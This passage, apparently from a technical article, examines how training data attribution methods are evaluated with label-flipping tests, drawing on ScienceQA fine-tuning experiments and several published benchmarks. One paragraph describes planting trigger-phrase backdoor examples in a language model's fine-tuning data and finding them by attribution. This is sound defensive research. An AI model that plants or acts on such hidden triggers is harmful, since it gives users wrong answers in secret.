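They used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Each response gives a short explanation and then the answer. They left 4,000 of the 5,000 training examples clean. In 500, they changed only the final answer. In one of these, the explanation still argued that a car key is about two inches long, but the response then chose "2 feet". In another 500, they kept the correct answer but replaced the explanation with one from a different question, where possible on the same topic and with the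 same answer letter. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, for one epoch with LoRA and used 500 clean examples as the trusted set.

As in their CIFAR-10 experiment, they varied the behaviour function, using the average loss over the whole response, the average loss over the explanation, the logit of the answer token, or that logit's margin over the strongest other choice. They combined each function with Grad-Dot, TracIn, TRAK and LESS (a gradient method for selecting fine-tuning data) and averaged the results over three seeds.

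For wrong answers, the answer logit and answer margin reached an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, while the explanation loss reached only 0.11 to 0.13. Random order scores about 0.10. For mismatched explanations, the explanation loss did better. Grad-Dot had an average precision of 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The better measure also changed with the type of error in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

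Average precision for one kind of error counts examples with the other kind as clean. A method that ranked all 1,000 corrupted examples first, but in random order, would score only about 0.5 for each kind. The figures above 0.9 therefore mean that the method found wrong answers and distinguished them from bad explanations.

### How a long response hides one wrong token

The loss over the whole response was better at finding mismatched explanations than wrong answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues think that averaging over the tokens dilutes the signal from the answer. Take a response of 40 tokens in which the 39 tokens other than the answer have a loss of 0.50 each. If the answer token has a loss of 0.05 when it is correct and 3.00 when it is wrong, the average loss is

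- correct: (39 × 0.50 + 0.05) / 40 = 0.489
- wrong: (39 × 0.50 + 3.00) / 40 = 0.563

Averaging the loss over the whole response shrinks a difference of 2.95 on one token to 0.074. A correct response whose explanation is slightly harder to predict, with an average loss of 0.58 per token, has an average loss of 0.567 overall and looks worse than the wrong response.

Averaging over tokens dilutes the answer's contribution to a gradient dot product twice, once for each response. The gradient of an averaged loss is the average of the token gradients, so the dot product between two 40-token responses averages over 1,600 pairs of tokens, only one of which compares the two answers. If the behaviour function is the answer logit of the trusted example, there are only 40 pairs, one of which compares the two answers. The explanation loss leaves out the trusted example's answer token, which fits its near-chance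 results on wrong answers. A mismatched explanation affects most of the tokens, so averaging preserves much more of the signal.

The experiment omits an obvious baseline, each training example's loss on its own answer token. If that loss found the wrong answers equally well, much of the answer logit's success might come from using the right token rather than from attribution.

Other results suggest that gradients from both examples being compared are needed. Similarity between the model's internal representations of two examples was at chance, with an average precision of 0.100 for wrong answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues then weighted this similarity by two gradients, one showing how the representation affects the training example's loss and the other how it affects the trusted example's answer logit. Using either gradient alone lowered average precision to about 0.05 in layers 24 to 32. Using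 both raised it to 0.984 in layer 32, but to no more than 0.557 in the last layer. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the training example's gradient alone gave most of the improvement.

In a related test, they planted 500 examples that link a trigger phrase in a certain context to wrong answers. TracIn found these examples with an average precision of 0.872 using the answer logit and 0.481 using the response loss. Removing the 500 examples ranked highest by answer logit and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%. Removing exactly the planted examples cut it to 5.0%.

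### From fine-tuning to pretraining data

All these experiments used corrupted fine-tuning datasets of a few thousand examples. This test is much harder to run on pretraining data, because the text has no labels and many documents may support the same prediction. The closest tests for pretraining check whether attribution methods can find correct text that taught the model something specific.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could identify as having a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained a second model without them. If only the first model handled a test sentence correctly, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences as the most influential for it. Retraining confirms that the examples the method is expected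 to find affect the model's output, which a label-flipping test usually assumes.

With the largest grammar model, up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the target property for one construction ("there are few cars"), but at most 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, had a perfect score on reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on facts and two of the other three constructions. Each model was trained with only one seed.

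However, a sentence without the target property isn't necessarily a false positive. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and many other highly ranked sentences were partly relevant in the same way. Facts were also hard to remove. The Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% without the sentences that supported them.

Invented facts avoid this problem, since the model can learn them only from the planted documents. *DataDignity* (2026) continues pretraining existing models on made-up encyclopaedia articles, asks questions about the articles, and measures how often the correct source appears among the top k documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also uses fictitious facts and changes one property of the training text at a time. Redundant documents and distractors made attribution worse. Combining only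 the highest token scores in each document improved it, which is another way to keep a few relevant tokens from being lost in an average.

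## What a high or low result says about an attribution method

Researchers often treat a good label-flipping result as evidence that an attribution method is accurate. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. Flipped examples have unusually high self-influence.
2. An accurate attribution method therefore gives them unusually high scores.
3. This method gives them unusually high scores.
4. So this method is accurate.

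Yang and colleagues state the first of these explicitly. Zhu and Cangelosi also describe high self-influence as typical of mislabelled examples, but they say it is typical of outliers too.

Statement 4 doesn't follow from statements 1 to 3, because an inaccurate method may also give flipped examples high scores. For example, training loss gives them high scores, even though it isn't an estimate of influence. A low AUC-ROC shows that a method is inaccurate only if the flipped examples have unusually high self-influence in the model under test, and sometimes they don't.

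### What the AUC-ROC leaves out

Suppose a model has 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples. An attribution method can produce 2.5 million scores for the effects of the training examples on the test predictions, but the usual flip test uses only a separate set of 5,000 self-influence scores. Replacing all 2.5 million scores with random numbers would therefore leave the AUC-ROC unchanged, even though the method could no longer show which training examples shaped a given prediction.

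Real methods compute both kinds of score from the same gradients, so the two are not independent. The flip test still checks only part of the calculation. With Grad-Dot, the score between two examples with gradients g and g′ is

‖g‖ · ‖g′‖ · cos(g, g′)

For self-influence the cosine is 1, so the score is ‖g‖². The test therefore checks the lengths of the gradients but not the angles between them, which determine whether a training example helps or harms the model on a particular test example. Suppose a test email's gradient has length 1, and two training emails have gradients of length 2 and 1 whose cosines with it are 0.1 and 0.9. The first training email has four times the self-influence of the second, but its effect on the test email is only 0.2, while the second's is 0.9.

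AUC-ROC also ignores the order of the scores within each group. It only compares flipped examples with clean ones, and at a flip rate of π, such pairs make up only about 2π(1 − π) of all pairs of training examples, or 18% at a 10% flip rate. Shuffling the scores among the clean examples, and separately among the flipped ones, wouldn't change the result. The test therefore can't show whether a method correctly identifies which clean examples matter most.

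### Good detection without predicting retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, provide a clear example of a method that passes the flip test but fails a direct check. They trained several networks on 10% of MNIST, removed 20 training examples one at a time, and compared the change in test loss that influence functions predicted with three references:

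- retraining from the original random parameters
- continuing to train from the final parameters
- the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF)

Computing the PBRF involves adjusting the trained parameters to raise the loss on the removed example, while penalising changes in the model's other predictions and large changes in the parameters. The table shows Spearman correlations with the influence functions' predictions.

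| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removed examples, a correlation must be well above 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, and none of the correlations with retraining from scratch are that high. Yet when Bae and colleagues trained the same kind of perceptron with random labels on 10% of the training examples, influence functions were better than random order at finding the wrong labels. When the examples were ranked by self-influence computed with the PBRF, over 80% of the wrong labels were in the first 20% of the ranking.

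In Bae and colleagues' view, influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF. Most of the disagreement between influence functions and retraining arises because retraining starts from other parameters, can move further from the trained model, and continues to improve a network that had not converged. Influence functions still predict the effect of retraining poorly, and the flip test doesn't detect this.

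*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses another reference, trajectory-specific leave-one-out. The researchers delete an example from a particular point in one training run, keep everything else the same, and measure the change in the final loss. Their method, Data Value Embedding, tracks how later training steps modify an example's effect. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.818 with this reference when the example was deleted from one epoch, and 0.682 when it was deleted from all ten. They found almost no correlation for influence functions, which they tested on a small perceptron.

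On flipped labels in CIFAR-10, however, the two methods were nearly tied, with AUC-ROCs of 0.667 for Data Value Embedding and 0.654 for influence functions. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.031 and 0.054. The two experiments used different datasets and networks, so they don't prove that the same scores were accurate in one and inaccurate in the other. Still, a large difference in how well the two methods predict the effects of removal did not show up in the flip test.

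### An exact method that ranks a clean example first

Least-squares regression shows how an accurate method can get a low score. Removing an example with residual r and leverage h increases the error on it to r/(1 − h), which raises its own loss by

(r²/2) · (1/(1 − h)² − 1)

This is exact leave-one-out self-influence, with no approximation and no training noise. Compare a flipped example with an ordinary input and a correctly labelled example with a rare input:

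| | Flipped, ordinary input | Clean, rare input |
|---|---|---|
| Residual r | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Leverage h | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Loss with the example in training | 0.405 | 0.080 |
| Loss after removing it | 0.413 | 0.099 |
| Increase | 0.008 | 0.019 |

The clean example has more than twice the self-influence of the flipped one, so an accurate method must rank it first. Ranking by training loss instead puts the flipped example first. Removing the flipped example changes little because many similar inputs already determine the model's prediction there. The clean example is rare and has few neighbours, so the model depends more on its label. A clean example with a residual of 0.4 has more self-influence than the flipped one once its leverage exceeds about 0.048.

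A dataset of such examples would give misleading results. Suppose 1,000 examples include 100 flipped ones like the one in the table, 200 rare clean ones, and 700 ordinary clean ones with a leverage of 0.01 and a residual of 0.1. Exact self-influence ranks the flipped examples above the 700 ordinary ones but below the 200 rare ones, so its AUC-ROC is 700/900, or 0.78. Training loss has an AUC-ROC of 1, so it is better here for cleaning the data. But if the goal is to find out what the model depends on, a perfect method has an AUC-ROC of 0.78, and a method with 0.95 must be ranking some examples incorrectly.

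The size of those mistakes has a lower bound. If A is the AUC-ROC of one ranking and B that of another, and neither ranking has ties, the share D of flipped–clean pairs that they order differently satisfies

|A − B| ≤ D ≤ min(A + B, 2 − A − B)

A method with an AUC-ROC of 0.95 therefore disagrees with exact self-influence on at least 17% of these pairs. Two rankings with the same AUC-ROC can also disagree on many pairs, unless that value is close to 1 or 0. For example, if both score 0.78, they can disagree on up to 44% of the pairs.

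### When the reference itself scores 0.627

A tester rarely knows what AUC-ROC an accurate method should reach on a neural network. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, measured it for one definition of accuracy. They consider someone who has the training data and the finished model, but no checkpoints and no way to repeat the original training. That person cannot find out how much an example contributed during training, but can measure how sensitive the finished model is to it.

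Their reference for this sensitivity is further training. Starting from the final parameters, they train the model a little longer on all the data, and separately on the data without example i. The score of example i is the difference in output between the two resulting models, averaged over many random data orders. Subtracting the result for the full data removes the change caused by training longer.

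To check that this reference was sensible, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of a small subset of the training examples and used the further-training scores to find them. After one epoch of further training, the AUC-ROCs over 40 trials were:

| Dataset | Task | AUC-ROC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.995 | 0.003 |
| FICO | Credit risk | 0.758 | 0.008 |
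| Folktables | Income from census data | 0.627 | 0.012 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that further training is consistent with the detection of mislabelled data, and all three results are above chance. But the results also show that an accurate method need not have an AUC-ROC near 1. On Folktables, a method that reproduced the reference perfectly would score 0.627. A method that scored 0.75 would be better at finding flipped labels but worse at estimating the model's sensitivity.

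The data probably explains much of the difference. The sentiment of a short review is usually clear, so a flipped label contradicts many other labels. Two people with almost the same age, job and education may earn quite different incomes, so a flipped income label often looks plausible.

On SST-2, a low AUC-ROC would be evidence against a method. The reference separates flipped from clean examples almost perfectly, so a method with an AUC-ROC of 0.60 must disagree with it on at least 39% of flipped–clean pairs. Computing the reference on a small subset first would show whether a low AUC-ROC is evidence against the method, but it takes a lot of compute. The SST-2 detection experiment alone required about 400 GPU-hours.

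Wei and colleagues also used the further-training scores as a reference for existing gradient methods, this time on test predictions. Grad-Dot and DataInf were often close to the reference after a little further training, but agreed with it less as training continued. Influence functions with iterative solvers agreed with it less closely but more steadily. All the methods agreed with the reference much less on SST-2 and CIFAR-10 than on the tabular datasets. So the dataset where flipped labels were easiest to find was also one of the two where gradient methods approximated the reference worst.

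### Noisy estimates of the right quantity

Retraining-based methods estimate the effect of an example by training many models on different subsets. They measure real effects, but with only a limited number of models the estimates can be very noisy. Wang and colleagues tested three such methods, each with 1,000 training runs:

- Data Shapley averages the benefit of adding an example to subsets of different sizes.
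- The empirical influence function compares models trained with and without the example.
- Datamodels fit a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were in the training set.

They compared these with four methods that need no such retraining. One of them, KNN-Shapley, values each example by its contribution to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which here uses features from the network's last layer.

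The experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them with random wrong labels, and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. In a second test, the researchers trained on only the images each method rated most valuable and measured test accuracy. All results are averages over three runs.

| Method | AUC-ROC for wrong labels | Accuracy with best 20% | Accuracy with best 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley | 0.760 | 0.354 | 0.525 |
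| Data Value Embedding | 0.667 | 0.391 | 0.566 |
| Influence function | 0.654 | 0.320 | 0.530 |
| Data Shapley | 0.582 | 0.317 | 0.527 |
| Empirical influence function | 0.552 | 0.342 | 0.530 |
| Datamodels | 0.520 | 0.342 | 0.534 |
| TRAK, one model | 0.511 | 0.329 | 0.517 |
| Random choice | – | 0.350 | 0.525 |

Datamodels were close to chance even after 1,000 training runs. Wang and colleagues blame inefficient sampling and the randomness of retraining. Each linear model also has about as many coefficients as there were training runs, which leaves little data to average out the noise. The low AUC-ROC is a fair measure of the scores from 1,000 runs, but it is weak evidence of how datamodels would do with 100,000.

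KNN-Shapley was clearly the best at finding wrong labels but no better than random at selecting 60% of the data. Wang and colleagues suggest that it gives similar images similar scores, so the selected images lack variety. Data Value Embedding came second at finding wrong labels and first in selection at every size they tried. Ranking the methods by AUC-ROC alone would not have shown this difference.

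### The dattri benchmark

Deng and colleagues ran the flip test, leave-one-out correlation and LDS side by side on nine attribution methods. Not every model was suitable for every test:

| Model and data | Parameters | Training examples | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 7,840 | 5,000 | LOO, LDS, AUC-ROC |
| Three-layer perceptron, MNIST | 0.11 million | 5,000 | LOO, LDS, AUC-ROC |
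| ResNet-9, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 | 4.83 million | 5,000 | LDS |
| ResNet-9, all of CIFAR-10's classes | 4.83 million | 5,000 | AUC-ROC |
| Music Transformer, piano music | 13.3 million | 5,000 | LDS |
| NanoGPT, Shakespeare | 10.7 million | 3,921 | LDS |

The next table gives their overall ratings, where 0 means similar to random, + means better than random, and ++ means much better. The "linear" columns are for logistic regression and the others are for the neural networks. The first four methods are influence functions that differ in how they handle the inverse Hessian.

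| Method | LOO, linear | LDS, linear | AUC-ROC, linear | LOO, networks | LDS, networks | AUC-ROC, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit inverse | ++ | ++ | ++ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conjugate gradients | ++ | ++ | ++ | 0 | + | + |
| LiSSA | ++ | ++ | ++ | 0 | + | + |
| Arnoldi | + | + | ++ | 0 | 0 | + |
| TracIn | + | + | ++ | 0 | + | + |
| Grad-Dot | + | + | ++ | 0 | + | + |
| Grad-Cos | + | + | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
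| Representer points | + | + | ++ | 0 | 0 | + |
| TRAK | ++ | ++ | ++ | 0 | ++ | ++ |

With logistic regression, eight of the nine methods did very well on flipped labels, and some AUC-ROCs on MNIST were close to 1. The flip test was too easy to separate influence functions and TRAK from the simpler gradient methods, though LOO and LDS still did. A near-perfect result on a linear model is therefore a good check that the code works, but it shows little else about the method.

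On neural networks, leave-one-out correlation was near chance for every method, while LDS and the flip test gave conflicting results for three. Grad-Cos predicts the outputs of retrained models better than chance but can't rank examples by self-influence, because it uses only the angles between gradients. Representer points have a flip-test AUC-ROC above chance but an LDS near zero, probably because their self-influence, like training loss, reflects how badly the model fits a label. Influence functions with the Arnoldi approximation show the same pattern. The explicit inverse has a 0 in every network column, but it ran out of memory even on the perceptron, so those zeros are not evidence that its scores were wrong.

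For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, all the methods did much worse than on MNIST, and only TRAK's AUC-ROC was above chance. This could mean that the other methods failed to approximate influence in a larger network, or that the network had learned the flipped labels so well that their gradients were tiny. The LDS results don't show which explanation is right, because Deng and colleagues measured LDS only on images of cats and dogs. Again, only TRAK scored more than trivially, and only when it averaged over several models.

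TRAK did not keep its advantage in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where a single-model version scored 0.511 and influence functions scored 0.654. The two experiments used different networks, amounts of data and numbers of models, so their results don't contradict each other. But neither shows that one method is generally better at finding flipped labels.

The benchmark has two further weaknesses. Deng and colleagues don't report the flip rate, so other researchers can't judge how hard the test was. They also report each method's best result over a range of settings, which for the AUC-ROC means they used the corruption mask to choose the settings. They tried six damping values for the influence functions with an explicit inverse, for example, but only two projection sizes for TRAK.

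### Why the flip test is still useful

The flip test takes few resources, the researcher knows which labels were flipped, and finding wrong labels is a real use of attribution. Many researchers who use the test claim only that attribution can help with this task. For example, Zhu and Cangelosi conclude from their experiment that influence functions could help find mislabelled data in large datasets. In quanda, Bareeva and colleagues list mislabelling detection as a downstream task, separate from the metrics that compare scores with a ground truth.

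Wang and colleagues say that they did not design their method for detection or selection, and that their experiments on these tasks mainly serve to check its fidelity where exact leave-one-out takes too much computation. The flip test supports this kind of claim only weakly.

The test can also reveal implementation problems. If gradient norm has an AUC-ROC of 0.95 and an influence function has 0.55 on the same model, the gradients clearly contain information about the flips, and the inverse Hessian removes it. Leverage may legitimately cause this, but it is at least as likely that the solver did not converge. But Bae and colleagues point out that an indirect test makes it hard to improve one component, such as the solver, because nobody knows what an exact calculation would have produced.

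### Which test to pair with it

Leave-one-out correlation checks individual scores directly, including their signs and their effects on particular predictions. With logistic regression, it is close to an exact test. With neural networks, the tester has to average out noise and choose what to compare the scores with. A tester who continues training from the final parameters should subtract the effect of the longer training. In one comparison on MNIST by Bae and colleagues, this raised the Spearman correlation with influence functions from −0.14 to 0.53. The PBRF gives even higher correlations, but Wei and colleagues object that its objective is designed to be close to influence functions. Agreement with the PBRF shows that the approximation works as intended, but doesn't show that it answers the user's question.

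For each prediction, LDS tests many training examples' scores, most of which the flip test never uses. It assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, and it usually compares models trained on half the data, so it may miss what happens when one example is removed. It also describes a training procedure rather than one trained model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, TRAK scores from a wider ResNet-9 predicted the outputs of retrained standard ResNet-9s with an LDS of 0.324, the same as the standard network's own scores. Scores from a related network with 1.5% of the parameters reached 0.212. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that the scores explain why one model made its prediction. Training noise and a limited number of subsets affect the usual LDS. Vary and colleagues distinguish it from the value that would remain without training noise,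 so a report should state which one it gives.

Remove-and-retrain tests whether removing examples according to the ranking has the predicted effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues used it alongside detection for this reason. The test covers only the examples at one end of the ranking, and a method can do well on it by selecting a varied group of examples rather than by scoring each one correctly. For individual predictions, researchers can use a brittleness test, which counts how many of the most influential training examples they must remove before the retrained model's prediction changes. This is close to what people want from an explanation, but it requires training new models for every prediction tested.

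| Claim about the method | Pair the flip test with |
|---|---|
| It finds wrong labels | Simple baselines and real human label errors |
| Removing the examples it flags improves the model | Remove-and-retrain, compared with removing equally many random examples |
| It predicts how different training data would change the outputs | LDS, with a correction for training noise |
| It estimates the effect of one example | Exact leave-one-out on a linear model, then averaged leave-one-out on a network |
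| It shows which examples a given prediction depends on | A brittleness test on a sample of predictions |
| It describes one particular trained model | Further training from that model |

Quanda also includes two checks that need no retraining. For model randomisation, the tester replaces the trained parameters with random ones and computes the attribution scores again. If the scores hardly change, they have little to do with what the model learned. Top-k cardinality takes the k most influential training examples for each test prediction and counts how many different examples appear in total. A low count may mean that the method returns the same examples whatever the prediction.

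A low top-k cardinality doesn't always mean the method is wrong, though. Wei and colleagues left out 50 SST-2 training examples one at a time and used further training to measure each one's influence on 100 test reviews. The same two short texts were the most influential for almost all of the reviews, so a method that agreed perfectly with this reference would get a very low top-k cardinality.
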